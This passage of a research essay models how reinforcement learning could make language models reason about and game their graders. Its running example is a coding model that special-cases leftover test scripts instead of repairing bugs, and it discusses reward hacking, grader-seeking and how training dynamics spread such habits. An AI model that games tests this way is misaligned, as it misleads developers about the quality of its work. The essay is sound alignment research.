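Dividing by $\sigma$ can also change which policy training favours. Suppose some attempts in a group special-case and the others repair, and all face the same rule. Special-casing scores 0.3 more than repairing under rule A and 1 less under rule B, but after the division both differences count equally. If rule A applies in 60% of tasks and the model has no evidence about which rule it faces, the updates favour special-casing. The model would end up averaging 0.60, well short of the optimum of 0.82 from always repairing, and its policy would also be less honest. Developers can avoid the problem by not dividing by $\sigma$.

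The same division makes the clue much easier to learn for a model that does read the script. When the script is present, special-casing wins in 80% of groups and loses in 20%, so the signal is clear. Without the division, the larger loss under rule B nearly cancels the frequent small gains. How strongly training rewards inference therefore depends on the algorithm as well as the tasks.

### Learning to look and learning to use what one finds

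Using the script takes two skills. The model has to look for it, and then act differently when it finds it. Let $x$ be the probability that the model looks, $y$ the probability that it special-cases after finding the script, and $c$ the score it loses by looking. If it otherwise repairs every bug, its average score is

$$J = 0.82 + x(0.024y - c).$$

A model gains nothing by looking if it never special-cases, and it can't practice using what it finds unless it looks. If looking carries a penalty of 0.001 points, it raises the score overall only when $y$ is above 1/24, or about 4%. Below that, training discourages looking, even though a model that always looked and always used the script would score 0.843.

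The same problem remains when the information is more valuable. If the model can find out the rule for certain by giving up 0.05 points, it has to special-case in more than 28% of the rule A tasks before finding out is worthwhile. To teach the model both skills, a developer could initially give a separate reward for looking, or provide worked examples of the whole procedure. The difficulty could be useful to a developer who doesn't want the model to learn them, but they shouldn't rely on it if the model already knows how to read a test script.

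### Penalties and small changes

Developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, $\pi_0$. The usual penalty is $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the two models' probabilities differ. For a single choice with average score $\bar R(a,h)$, the best policy under this combined objective is

$$\pi(a \mid h) \propto \pi_0(a \mid h) \, e^{\bar R(a,h)/\beta}.$$

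If the starting model special-cases 1% of the time when it sees the script, and $\beta$ is 0.1, the advantage of 0.04 raises that rate only to about 1.5%. The model special-cases more often than not only if $\beta$ is below about 0.009. The penalty therefore keeps the model close to its starting behavior when the advantage is small, but has much less effect when the advantage is large.

Some training omits this penalty. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, left it out when they compared six algorithms. In a separate run that included the penalty, with a coefficient of 0.001, the model was about as accurate on its first attempt as one trained without it, but solved many fewer problems when allowed 128 attempts.

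Even without a penalty, reinforcement learning tends to make small changes to the weights. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2025) found that training on worked examples, or on a stronger model's answers, changed the weights ten to a hundred times as much as reinforcement learning did. Keeping only the most important direction of reinforcement learning's change to each weight matrix recovered about 99% of the model's reasoning performance on average.

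A small change in a model's weights can cause a large change in its behaviour. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a base model write mathematics solutions, but substituted the RL-trained model's top token wherever the two models' top choices differed. This replaced only about 4% of the tokens, yet it nearly doubled the length of the solutions and recovered 90.5% of the improvement from training. A similarly small change might be enough to make a model check which tests a grader uses.

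### Whether training adds new abilities

If reinforcement learning only makes existing behaviour more frequent, the starting model limits what it can achieve. Yue and colleagues began the current dispute over this by measuring *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. Trained models solved more problems on the first attempt, but their base models solved more when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of them than its trained version at 128 attempts. The base models also assigned fairly high probability to the trained models' solutions, which suggests that they could have produced them.

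Yue and colleagues use the base model's pass@256, the share of problems it solves at least once in 256 attempts, as a rough upper limit on the accuracy that training could achieve with one attempt. All six algorithms fell more than 40 percentage points short of this limit. In one run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share that the model could solve in 256 attempts fell.

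This is good evidence that training leaves many solutions unused, but the 40-point gap exaggerates how far the policies are from optimal. If a problem has four equally likely answers and no further evidence, a model that guesses at random will almost certainly find the right one within 256 attempts, but no policy can expect to be right more than 25% of the time on its first attempt. Mathematics problems contain the information needed to solve them, but a model with limited time may be unable to extract it.

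Results published in 2026 by Zhang, Lu and colleagues partly support both sides. Across 120 competition problems, training raised first-attempt accuracy from 10.3% to 19.8%. With 256 attempts per problem, the trained model solved 61.4% and the base model 61.6%. But a mixture of the two models solved 67.5%, so the trained model's choices were useful in ways that its own score at 256 attempts did not reflect. They do not conclude that training created new reasoning paths.

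*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes the loss of coverage to problems that the base model solves only occasionally. Training can make the model settle on one approach and lose a rarer one that works. Cai, Fang and colleagues added a few worked solutions from a stronger model for problems at or just beyond the limit of what their model could solve, then applied reinforcement learning. Over three rounds, this raised average pass@256 to 9.8 percentage points above the base models' average, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. This shows that the limit can move, but part of the improvement came from the stronger model's solutions.

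*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can create new abilities without a teacher by improving the individual steps of a solution. For example, if a problem needs five steps and the base model gets each one right 20% of the time, it would solve the whole problem about once in 3,000 attempts and would probably fail 256 times in a row. If training on easier problems raised each step to 90%, the model would solve the problem 59% of the time. Whether this is a new ability or better use of old ones depends partly on how "new ability" is defined.

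It is unsettled whether reinforcement learning can extend what a base model can solve. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, cites a result by Davis and Recht that one family of reinforcement learning algorithms makes no progress if the base model never produces a correct answer. It also reports the view that new kinds of task and longer training can extend what a model can solve. The experiments here mostly use models with between 3 and 32 billion parameters and fairly short training runs. Their results may not carry over to leading reasoning models, for which reinforcement learning uses at least as much computing power as pretraining, according to *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety*.

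The dispute matters less for premise 3 than it might seem, because a base model that sometimes reads a test file and guesses how its work will be graded already has the relevant ability. Even if Yue and colleagues are right that reinforcement learning adds no new abilities, it could make the model do this routinely.

### A near-optimal score without inference

Training can also come very close to the best possible score without teaching the model to use the evidence. In the coding example, a model that repairs every bug averages 0.82, and using the script raises this only to 0.844. If a model acts optimally except that it still repairs a fraction $q$ of the bugs where it finds the script, its average score is

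$$J = 0.844 - 0.024q.$$

A model that never uses the script gets 97% of the maximum score. To be sure that a model uses the script at least half the time, a developer would need to know that its score is within 0.012 of the maximum. For 90% of the time, the score would need to be within 0.0024.

Developers have reasons to stop before reaching that precision. Cai, Cao and colleagues propose saving computing power by predicting the final weights from the early part of a training run. Their method is up to 2.5 times faster and keeps more than 96% of the model's reasoning performance. By that standard, a model that always repairs would count as fully trained. Zhang, Lu and colleagues chose the version of their model from step 460 because it was the most accurate on a separate set of problems. That is a sensible way to choose a useful model, but it doesn't establish that the model had learned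 everything it could from training.

A high score is stronger evidence that a model infers the rule when evidence about the rule can raise the score more. If the model could learn the rule for certain without losing any score, it could average 1 instead of 0.82. A model within 0.024 of that maximum would have to act on the rule in at least 87% of the tasks where doing so changes the best action. To conclude from a high score that a model infers its grader's rules, one therefore has to know how well it could have scored without inferring them.

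### Whether a tendency still follows

Defenders of the Bayes-optimality argument reply that exploration is a much smaller barrier for language models than for Turner's robot, because the models are trained on text about software tests, exams and reinforcement learning before their own reinforcement learning begins. Turner has since accepted this point and withdrawn his argument that thoughts about reward would come too late in training to become important. He still does not expect ordinary training to produce models that mainly pursue the reward signal itself.

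Pretraining can turn a behaviour that would probably never occur during training into one that occurs constantly. Yue and colleagues used 128 problems per batch and 8 attempts at each, or 1,024 attempts. If a model considers the grader in 1% of its attempts, it will do so about ten times per batch. If it does so once in a million attempts, the chance that it does so at all in 460 batches is about 38%.

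Defenders can also say that training doesn't need to reach the optimum, as long as more training tends to produce more score inference. This claim is more plausible, but it doesn't follow from premise 2, because the location of the optimum doesn't determine which way a policy moves from where it starts.

For the model that has to look for the script, whether training reaches the optimum can depend on how often the model special-cases at the start, even when the tasks, scores and optimal policy are the same. Suppose looking lowers the score by 0.001 points, looking is rare at first, and training follows the exact gradient, adjusting the log-odds of looking and of special-casing at the same rate. If the model initially special-cases 2% of the time when it finds a script, looking becomes about 30% less common at first, then recovers and spreads. If it initially special-cases only 0.1% of the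 time, looking would become about $10^{16}$ times rarer before it could start to recover, so in practice the model stops looking.

Sufficiently small, exact gradient steps tend to raise the average score. But a model can raise its score without working out the scoring rule, by writing better code, avoiding formatting errors or adopting a habit that works under most graders. Training favours working out the rule only if the model already does so often enough, doing so improves the score given the model's other behaviour, and the algorithm can detect the improvement. These conditions may well hold for capable pretrained models, but the claim that training tends to produce models that work out the rule requires evidence that they do.

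## How score reasoning can spread before training reaches the optimum

A weaker version of premise 3, which doesn't mention the optimum, is that *score reasoning* becomes more common as training goes on. In score reasoning, a model works out what the grader will reward and acts on it. Attempts that include score reasoning tend to score higher, and training strengthens whatever those attempts contain. Turner's objection about exploration mostly doesn't apply to this version, because pretrained models already do some score reasoning. But the outcome then depends on facts that don't affect the Bayes-optimal policy, such as how common score reasoning is at the start of training and how quickly competing habits improve.

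### How fast a rare habit grows

Suppose score reasoning appears in a share $p$ of attempts and raises the average score by $g$. If training follows the gradient and adjusts the log-odds $\theta = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, then

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = p(1-p)\,g,$$

the same formula that applied to special-casing in the coding example. The time it takes to go from a starting share $p_0$ to one half is

$$T = \frac{1}{g}\left[\frac{1}{p_0} - \frac{1}{1-p_0} + 2\log\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}\right].$$

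Starting from 1%, this is about $108/g$. The rise from 1% to 2% takes nearly half of that time, because training can reinforce the habit only when it occurs, and at first it rarely does.

Biologists often use a different growth law, *replicator dynamics*, in which each type multiplies at its own fixed rate. The log-odds grow at rate $g$ whatever the share, so going from 1% to 50% takes only about $4.6/g$. In the coding example, looking for the leftover script and using it adds 0.024 to the average score, so this rise would take about 4,500 units of time under the gradient and about 190 under replicator dynamics. The length of a unit depends on the learning rate, so the effect of a rarer start is more informative than the absolute times. Starting from 0.1% instead of 1% takes about nine times as long under the gradient, but only one and a half times as long under replicator dynamics.

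*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes the training of a language model, derives the gradient law for the GRPO algorithm. If a behaviour raises the score by $g$, attempts that include it score $(1-p)g$ above the average and the others score $pg$ below it. Each kind of attempt pushes the policy towards itself in proportion to its share and its margin. The log-odds $L$ of the behaviour therefore change at the rate

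$$\frac{dL}{dt} \approx 2\kappa\eta\, g\, p(1-p),$$

where $\kappa\eta$ is a single constant for the training recipe.

Other companies' reports had claimed that most behaviour relevant to safety is already in place before reinforcement learning, once the model has trained on example answers. The Beam developers found that behaviour at that stage was informative, but that its frequency could change dramatically afterwards. They predicted the changes better by combining how common a behaviour was with how much the reward favoured it, and they compared predicted with actual gains in reward across 318 training runs. This is better evidence for the growth law than a simulation would be, but the developers chose which behaviours to target, and score reasoning may be harder to count.

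### Habits that spread without raising the score

A habit can also spread without raising the score. If a model happens to work most carefully in the attempts where it mentions the tests, training will strengthen both habits. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) studies this effect with the *Price equation*, which George Price developed in 1970 to track how a trait's average changes between generations.

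Let $s$ measure how strongly an attempt shows some trait, and let $\omega$ be the attempt's probability after an update divided by its probability before. The average level $T$ of the trait then changes by

$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s) + E[\omega\,\Delta s].$$

The covariance is positive when the update tends to raise the probability of attempts that show the trait. The second term covers changes in how strongly the same attempt shows the trait. It is zero for any trait that can be judged from the text alone, since a flattering answer is equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote it.

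If each attempt either shows a habit or doesn't, the covariance equals $p(1-p)$ times the difference in average $\omega$ between attempts with the habit and attempts without it. That difference stays roughly constant under replicator dynamics but shrinks under the gradient law as the habit gets rarer. The Price equation holds in both cases, so it doesn't determine which growth law a training run follows.

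Soubki and colleagues first simulated a policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. They gave some actions a trait that did not affect the reward but was more common among good actions in one case and among bad actions in another. Over 2,000 updates, the policy came to choose actions with the trait more often in the first case and less often in the second.

They then trained a language model with half a billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's own answer was correct. When the suggestions were right 10% or 25% of the time, the trained models ignored them. When they were right half the time, one of three runs ended with a model that followed almost every wrong suggestion in a later test. At 75% and 90%, two of three runs did.

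These runs are a small example of training that spreads a habit and stops short of the optimum. Without any suggestions, the same model learned to answer 99% of the questions correctly, so it could do the arithmetic. A model that always follows suggestions that are right 75% of the time scores only about 75%. Following them probably earned more reward early in training, while the model was still bad at arithmetic, and then reduced the pressure to learn arithmetic. This isn't score reasoning, because the suggestions were clues to the answer and contained no information about the grader, but it shows that training can reinforce the use of a convenient clue over a better method. Runs with the same mix of suggestions ended in opposite habits, so luck also matters a lot.

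In a third experiment, Soubki and colleagues tracked 15 internal features of a two-billion-parameter model over 20 updates. Features associated with high reward at the start generally became more active, and those associated with low reward became less active. Most of this change had happened by the fifth update, while accuracy was still improving. The predicted and measured changes had a correlation of 0.98.

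That agreement was guaranteed, apart from sampling error, because the researchers computed $\omega$ from the model after each update and froze the layers in which they measured the features. They describe the equation as an accounting method that cannot forecast a training run. A developer could still use it to check whether a given update made score reasoning more common, even if nobody set out to reward that reasoning.

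### Two routes to a high score

*Physics of RL* adds a competitor. It divides attempts into those that reason about the score and those that tackle the task directly, and it lets both routes improve with practice. In environment $i$, let $p_i$ be the share of attempts that use score reasoning, $u_i$ their average score, and $v_i$ the average score of the rest. The expected score is

$$J_i = p_i u_i + (1-p_i) v_i.$$

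The essay assumes the direct route consists of habits that work in one environment and may be useless in another, so it calls $v_i$ the "local skill". The difference $u_i - v_i$ is the *skill gap*.

All three quantities lie between 0 and 1, so each can be a logistic function $\sigma$ of an unbounded number, with $p_i = \sigma(z_i)$, $u_i = \sigma(x_i)$ and $v_i = \sigma(y_i)$. If training follows the gradient, one can write the model as

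$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = \alpha_z \sum_j C^z_{ij}\; p_j(1-p_j)(u_j - v_j),$$

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = \alpha_x \sum_j C^x_{ij}\; p_j\, u_j(1-u_j), \qquad \frac{dy_i}{dt} = \alpha_y \sum_j C^y_{ij}\; (1-p_j)\, v_j(1-v_j).$$

The first equation is the gradient law again, with the skill gap in place of $g$. The other two describe practice, where each route improves only as fast as the model uses it. The constants $\alpha$, which the essay calls *learnabilities*, set how quickly each quantity responds to training. The numbers $C_{ij}$ measure transfer, meaning how much an update in environment $j$ changes the model's behaviour in environment $i$.

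With a single environment, score reasoning can take over in two ways. It may start with a higher score than the direct route, which then improves too slowly to catch up. Or the two may start with equal scores, but score reasoning improves much faster once the model begins to use it. If neither happens, the direct route catches up while score reasoning is still rare, and training no longer favours score reasoning.

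Suppose score reasoning earns 0.8, the direct route starts at 0.5, and both $\alpha_y$ and $\alpha_z$ are 1. Hold the 0.8 fixed and ignore the small slowdown in the direct route as score reasoning takes a share of the attempts. The direct route then reaches 0.8 after about 6.5 units of time. Score reasoning's advantage over that period adds up to about 0.83. It needs a total of 108 to grow from 1% of attempts to 50%, so it falls far short.

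### Why more environments could change the winner

Now suppose there are $N$ identical environments, the model trains on all of them in parallel, and each gets as much training as the single one did. If an update in one environment has a fraction $c$ of its effect in every other, the corresponding learning speed rises by a factor of

$$1 + (N-1)c.$$

*Physics of RL* focuses on the case where score reasoning transfers well between environments and local skills hardly transfer. Training in every environment then strengthens the tendency to think about the grader, while each local skill improves almost only through training in its own environment. The *critical diversity* is the smallest number of environments at which score reasoning dominates.

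Suppose that, in the example, score reasoning transfers perfectly and the direct skill doesn't transfer at all. Score reasoning counts as the winner if it reaches half of all attempts before the direct route catches up. The total advantage is then about $0.83N$, which gives these approximate values.

| Starting share of score reasoning | Total advantage needed, gradient law | Critical diversity, gradient law | Total advantage needed, replicator dynamics | Critical diversity, replicator dynamics |
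|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13 | 16 | 2.2 | 3 |
| 1% | 108 | 130 | 4.6 | 6 |
| 0.1% | 1,013 | 1,220 | 6.9 | 9 |
| 0.01% | 10,017 | 12,000 | 9.2 | 12 |

Under the gradient law, if score reasoning is ten times rarer at the start, it needs roughly ten times as many environments to spread. The boundary between the two outcomes is therefore almost a straight line on a log-log plot. *Physics of RL* reports such a line and calls it a scaling law for the emergence of reward-seeking. Under replicator dynamics, the boundary would flatten out as score reasoning became rarer at the start, so initial rarity would be a much weaker protection.

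The essay then relaxes the assumption that environments are identical. In its simulations, each environment is a point in an abstract space, transfer between them weakens with distance, and the starting shares, skills and learnabilities are random. The simulations cover between 1 and 10,000 environments and three arrangements of the points, one of them in 100 dimensions. In all three, the boundary stays close to a straight line with a similar slope. The essay rescales each arrangement to keep the critical number manageable, so the slopes are meaningful but the numbers of environments are not.

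The author warns against taking the details of the model seriously. Real attempts don't divide neatly into two kinds, transfer effects may not simply add up, and practice at the task itself should also help a language model that thinks about the grader. The author proposes testing the model with small training runs. Researchers would choose environments in which score reasoning helps, train a language model on examples until it does some, and then measure how the habit grows and transfers. The main prediction is that a language model should need fewer such examples when it trains on more environments.

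### A fixed amount of training

The example gave every new environment its own training, so a hundred environments also meant a hundred times as much training. Developers usually have a fixed budget, and extra environments then leave less training for each. If $N$ environments share one run equally, the learning speed in each is

$$\frac{1 + (N-1)c}{N} = c + \frac{1-c}{N}$$

times what it would be if the whole run used a single environment. With perfect transfer this is 1 however many environments there are, and with no transfer it is $1/N$. Variety doesn't make score reasoning spread any faster in this case. It helps score reasoning by keeping the model bad at the individual tasks for longer, so that the skill gap stays open.

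This limits what variety can do. Even if the initial gap of 0.3 never closed, score reasoning would need $108/0.3$, or about 360 units of training, to go from 1% to 50%. A run of 200 units would bring it only to about 2.4%, however many environments the developer used.

The result also depends heavily on the assumption that direct skills don't transfer. If 10% of each improvement carried over to every other environment, variety could slow the learning of direct skills at most tenfold. The total advantage could not exceed about 8.3, and score reasoning would lose at every level of diversity unless it started in at least 16% of attempts. A starting share of 1% would be enough only if less than 0.8% of each improvement carried over, and programming skills surely transfer better than that between coding tasks. These limits would be less strict if score reasoning also improved with practice and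 that improvement transferred, because the gap between score reasoning and direct skills would last longer.

Apollo Research, with co-authors at three other organisations, has since developed a more general framework called *Trait Selection Decomposition*. It quantifies the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, so that researchers can compare arguments that have mostly been qualitative. They tested it on models trained with several reinforcement learning pipelines. The framework predicts that more varied training, at fixed compute, favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. The calculation above gives the same result when local skills transfer poorly. The prediction applies equally to the many other strategies that work across environments.

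### What the toy model leaves out

One commenter on *Physics of RL* wanted its model to account for how hard each route is to learn and use, and thought this could favour either score reasoning or local skills. If score reasoning generalises very well and local skills don't, learning one general method is much easier than learning thousands of special ones, so training should arrive at it however rare it was at first. But if score reasoning is useful only on top of a local skill, the AI being trained may do better to improve that skill and skip the extra step.

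The second possibility fits coding well. A model that guesses which tests the grader will run still has to write the program, so its score is its direct skill plus a bonus for knowing about the grader, minus any penalty for the additional reasoning. *Physics of RL* mentions a variant without the penalty and notes that it would make score reasoning more likely to win, since improving the direct skill no longer closes the gap. With a penalty, the result depends on whether the bonus or the penalty is larger. In the coding example, the bonus is 0.024. With a length penalty of 0.01, score reasoning would take about 7,700 units of time to climb from 1% to 50%, compared with about 4,500 without the penalty. With a penalty of 0.03, it would decline from the start.

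Another commenter welcomed the idea of learnability, which earlier discussions had not separated from how well a habit scores. A model that thinks explicitly about reward may try more promising strategies and so improve faster, even if it starts out no better. The commenter thought it just as plausible that motives specific to one kind of task would suggest better strategies for it. For example, someone who cares about clean code may notice improvements that someone thinking about the test suite would miss.

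Transfer may also be narrower than assumed in the model. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, restates the framework in terms of motivations, which lead to certain behaviours and grow when those behaviours earn reward. Puria notes that language models behave very differently depending on who appears to be judging them. This may be why the habit of satisfying automatic graders to the letter has stayed partly confined to tasks that use them. If so, adding coding environments would strengthen the habit in coding but have little effect elsewhere.

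Puria suggests that removing knowledge about grading from a model's training text could backfire. If the model can no longer tell graded tasks from ordinary ones, score reasoning might still earn reward in training but spread to tasks in general, including those judged by a person. Puria offers this as one possible scenario and does not expect it to be the most likely one. Removing knowledge of specific training environments seems safer, because it makes score reasoning rarer at the start and less effective in those environments.

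### How much the starting point decides

Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* studies a single task and varies only the model's starting behavior. In its first case, two actions earn the same reward and a third earns less. The model eventually settles on whichever of the two better actions was more common at the start. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) proves this for a policy that mixes several fixed strategies and follows the exact gradient. It shows that among strategies tied for the highest reward, the ratio of the more common to the less common one keeps growing.

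The effect can be large. Suppose 2% of attempts use one successful habit, 1% use another that scores equally well, and the remaining 97% fail. By the time failures have dropped to 5% of attempts, the first habit accounts for about 91% and the second for about 4%. Under replicator dynamics, the ratio would have stayed at two to one, with about 63% and 32%. When honest work and score reasoning earn the same reward, a modest early lead for either could therefore determine which one becomes dominant.

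When rewards differ, the starting point may only delay the outcome. Geodesic imagines a model that can properly solve 80% of its tasks and can also use a trick that always earns full reward without doing the work. If the trick is rare at first, the model learns to solve the tasks properly. With further training it switches to the trick, which still earns 0.2 more on average. The switch could take a very long time. By the growth formula above, a trick that appears in 1% of attempts once the model has learned to solve the tasks properly would need about 540 units of time to reach half of attempts, and one that appears in 0.01% would need about 50,000.

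Geodesic also simulated updates based on small samples of attempts, as in real training. Runs with identical starting points ended in different places, depending on which actions the model happened to try in the first few steps. Some starting points that did not lead to the trick under the exact gradient led to it in a fraction of these runs. Larger batches and smaller steps reduced this variation.

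The same mathematics applies to motives. If a wish to help and a wish to score well produce identical behaviour in training, they receive identical reward, and whichever was stronger at the start grows. Geodesic found that runs with different motives looked the same throughout training and behaved differently only on new tasks. According to Geodesic, *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* reports similar results in language models first trained on a deliberate mixture of behaviours. Nobody has yet shown that motives compete in this way in an ordinary training run, and Geodesic stresses that its simulations don't prove it. The simulations also cover only one task, so they aren't direct evidence about the effect of training on many tasks.

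### When variety helps honest habits just as much

A model can have general habits that are honest, such as rereading the request, checking its work and testing unusual inputs. The argument that varied training produces grader-seeking overlooks these, because it compares the general habit of thinking about the score only with narrow habits that work on single tasks. A commenter on *Physics of RL* pointed out that arithmetic generalises widely and has nothing to do with seeking reward. Someone replied that the same is probably true of most abstract reasoning skills developers want.

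Redwood Research regards reward-seeking as one of several motives that would lead a model to the highest possible reward, with no special advantage over the others. It also thinks developers can make honest motives lead to nearly as much reward, for instance through *inoculation prompting*, in which the training prompt openly permits an exploit so a model can use it without disobeying anyone.

If an honest general habit, such as careful work, raises the score as much as score reasoning does, transfers as well and takes no more effort, adding environments benefits both equally. Variety favours score reasoning only if the added environments include enough tasks where thinking about the grader raises the score more than careful work does. Suppose that both raise the score by 0.05 when the tests match the request, but score reasoning gains 0.3 more than careful work when the tests are faulty.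 Suppose also that score reasoning needs extra text, so a length penalty deducts 0.01 on every task. Score reasoning then has the higher average only if more than one task in thirty has faulty tests. A developer who adds a thousand well-checked environments lowers the proportion of faulty tests, which makes training less favourable to score reasoning even though it is more varied.

The starting shares also matter. If 5% of attempts begin with careful work and 1% with score reasoning, the gradient strengthens careful work faster at first unless score reasoning earns about five times as much reward. In this example, that would require faulty tests in about 70% of tasks. With faulty tests in 10% of tasks, score reasoning averages 0.07 and careful work 0.05, so careful work would spread first and score reasoning would overtake it only if training went on long enough.

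## Whether scoring well implies seeking the grader's approval

Even if training produces a policy with the highest possible score, that policy might not be grader-seeking. Premise 4 is that such a policy works by representing the scoring rule, and premise 5 is that it follows the score even where the score departs from what the designers wanted. Neither premise follows from optimality alone. Premise 4 is plausible for language models, though mostly because of what they learn before reinforcement learning begins. Premise 5 depends heavily on whether the grader makes mistakes that the model can predict.

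### Perfect play without a model of the game

A scoring rule could shape a policy by determining which actions training reinforces, without the policy containing anything that corresponds to the rule. Chess endgame tables are a similar case. They list the result of best play for every position with seven or fewer pieces, and a program that always moves to the position with the best listed result never makes a mistake. Software built the tables by working backwards from checkmate, but the program can use them without repeating that reasoning, and nothing in them corresponds to a threat, a plan or a weak pawn.

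A table of memorised training answers can score well without seeking the grader's approval. So can a policy that follows the posterior-mean reward, which is the average reward across the possible rules, weighted by how probable each rule is. In the bug-fixing example, a model can get the best possible score just by detecting the leftover script, without any concept of a grader.

A model that represented the rule would have an internal state that tracks which rule probably applies. Different kinds of evidence could shift this state, and the state would affect the model's choices in many kinds of task. A researcher could make the model switch from repairing to special-casing by changing the state directly, without changing the folder. The file detector would respond only to the script, so an unfamiliar clue about the same rule would not affect it.

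### What competent agents must encode about their world

An endgame table serves a single goal, getting the best result in a game of chess. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent that can achieve many different goals in the same world must encode how that world works. They assume that the world has finitely many states, that the agent always sees which state it is in and can get from any state to any other, and that the effects of actions never change. They also assume that the agent is told its goal, which is a sequence of up to $n$ sub-goals or a choice between such sequences, and that for every such goal its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

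The proof works by offering the agent bets. For example, suppose a robot faces a door that opens on 70% of pushes, and its goal covers its next 20 pushes. The robot first presses one of two buttons. If it presses the left button, it succeeds when the door opens at most $k$ times, and if it presses the right button, it succeeds when the door opens more than $k$ times. A perfect robot presses the right button for every $k$ up to 13 and the left button from 14 upwards. Someone who saw only which button it pressed for each $k$ could work out that the door opens about 14 times in 20.

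Repeating this for every state and action recovers a full model of the world. If a transition has probability $P$, the error in the estimate is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For a transition with probability one half and an agent with $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most about 0.075 when $n$ is 101 and about 0.024 when $n$ is 1,001. Richens and colleagues also tested the method in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the recovered model was still accurate on average as long as the agents did well on average.

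The theorem supports premise 4 less than it first appears to. It concerns the information in an agent's choices, so an enormous table listing the right button for every goal would satisfy it just as a network that reasons about doors would. Richens and colleagues say they prove that the policy contains a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. They also prove that no procedure can recover the transition probabilities from an agent that is optimal only for goals settled by its next step.

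The theorem also doesn't directly cover scoring rules. Its agent is told its goal and has to know the world, whereas the model in premise 1 has to work out part of the goal. One could treat the grader as part of the world and ask the model to bet on whether various programs would pass. A model that bet well on all of them would have to encode how the grader behaves. But in ordinary training the model only has to produce the program that scores best, which requires much less knowledge of the grader.

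Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and can't see the full state. The result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals still refer to the hidden states. The agent has to know the odds to choose the better bet, although it may never find out whether it won. If the goals refer only to what the agent can observe, it may not need to know the underlying world. A hidden test suite resembles the hidden-state case, since the score depends on something the model doesn't see. But the theorem recovers how the world works in general, not which of several rules applies in a particular case.

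### When different rules call for different actions

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) contains the closest result to premise 4, which concerns what an agent has to remember to do well. Suppose the bug-fixing model has to bet on whether the grader uses rule A (visible tests) or rule B (hidden tests). As before, rule A has a probability of 0.8 with the script and 0.3 without it. A model whose memory doesn't record whether it found the script has to bet the same way in both cases. If it always bets on rule A, it makes the best bet when the script is present. When the script is absent, it wins 30% of the time, while betting on rule B would win 70%.

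In general, if an event's probability differs from one half by $m$, and the model makes the worse bet with probability $w$, its success rate falls short of the best possible rate by a fraction

$$w \cdot \frac{4m}{1+2m}.$$

The shortfall is 57% in the case without the script, so it averages 29% if the two cases are equally common. No other way of betting does better without remembering the script, so a model with a smaller average shortfall must remember something that distinguishes the two cases. Nayebi proves the same for what he calls regimes, which are hidden conditions that change which bet is best. A hidden scoring rule can act as a regime. The proof requires only good average performance, so it also applies to models that are still not optimal after training.

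However, the model needs to retain only the information that the tasks make it use. Nayebi proves that even perfect bets don't generally reveal the underlying probabilities, because betting on rule A shows only that rule A is more likely than not. Recovering the probability takes a series of bets, each comparing the same event with a lottery with known odds.

Bug-fixing tasks could play the same role if they differed in how many visible tests were faulty. If repair scores $r$ under rule A, then special-casing is better when the probability of rule A exceeds $1/(2-r)$. This threshold is 0.59 when $r$ is 0.3, 0.77 when $r$ is 0.7 and 0.91 when $r$ is 0.9. A model that chose correctly across all these tasks would have to track the probability of rule A fairly precisely, at least between one half and one. Training on varied stakes therefore supports premise 4 in a way that training on varied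 subjects doesn't, because tasks with the same stakes require only one threshold, however many kinds of program they involve.

### Belief states in a network's activations

*Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) trained transformers to predict sequences produced by a process with hidden states. In one case the process had three hidden states, so a Bayesian observer's beliefs about the current state can be plotted as a point in a triangle. As the observer reads more of the sequence, the point jumps around the triangle and traces out a fractal. A linear projection of the network's activations closely reproduced this fractal.

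This is stronger evidence than the translation experiment by Mikulik and colleagues, because a linear projection is much less flexible than the extra network they used, which a reviewer suspected could match almost any two systems. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025) found the same structure in recurrent networks, and untrained networks matched it much less well.

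Later work extends the finding to situations closer to premise 1. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) trained transformers on records of two interacting systems and could read out the transformers' beliefs about each system separately. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) reports that large language models also form representations of beliefs, using the text in their context. A model that can keep separate beliefs about two interacting systems could plausibly do the same for a user and a grader.

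But these networks learned by predicting what comes next, which requires tracking anything that affects the next item, whereas reward training requires tracking only what changes the best action. The experiments are therefore better evidence of what a language model has learned before reinforcement learning than of what reinforcement learning adds. After pretraining, a model can probably represent a grader before anyone rewards it for doing so. This is a better reason to believe premise 4 for language models than anything in the mathematics of optimal policies, but it doesn't show whether the model's choices depend on that representation.

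Whether the argument needs premise 4 depends on how one defines the worry. *Reward is not the optimization target* counts an agent as a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses reward over completing the task, even if it has no explicit representation of reward. Højmark and colleagues call a policy reward-seeking only to the extent that it represents the grader, the reward signal or the oversight process and acts on its beliefs about them. A model that cheats by habit would meet the first definition but not the second. It could do real damage, but it would probably adapt less well than a reward-seeking model to a grader unlike any it had encountered.

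### Three targets in one task

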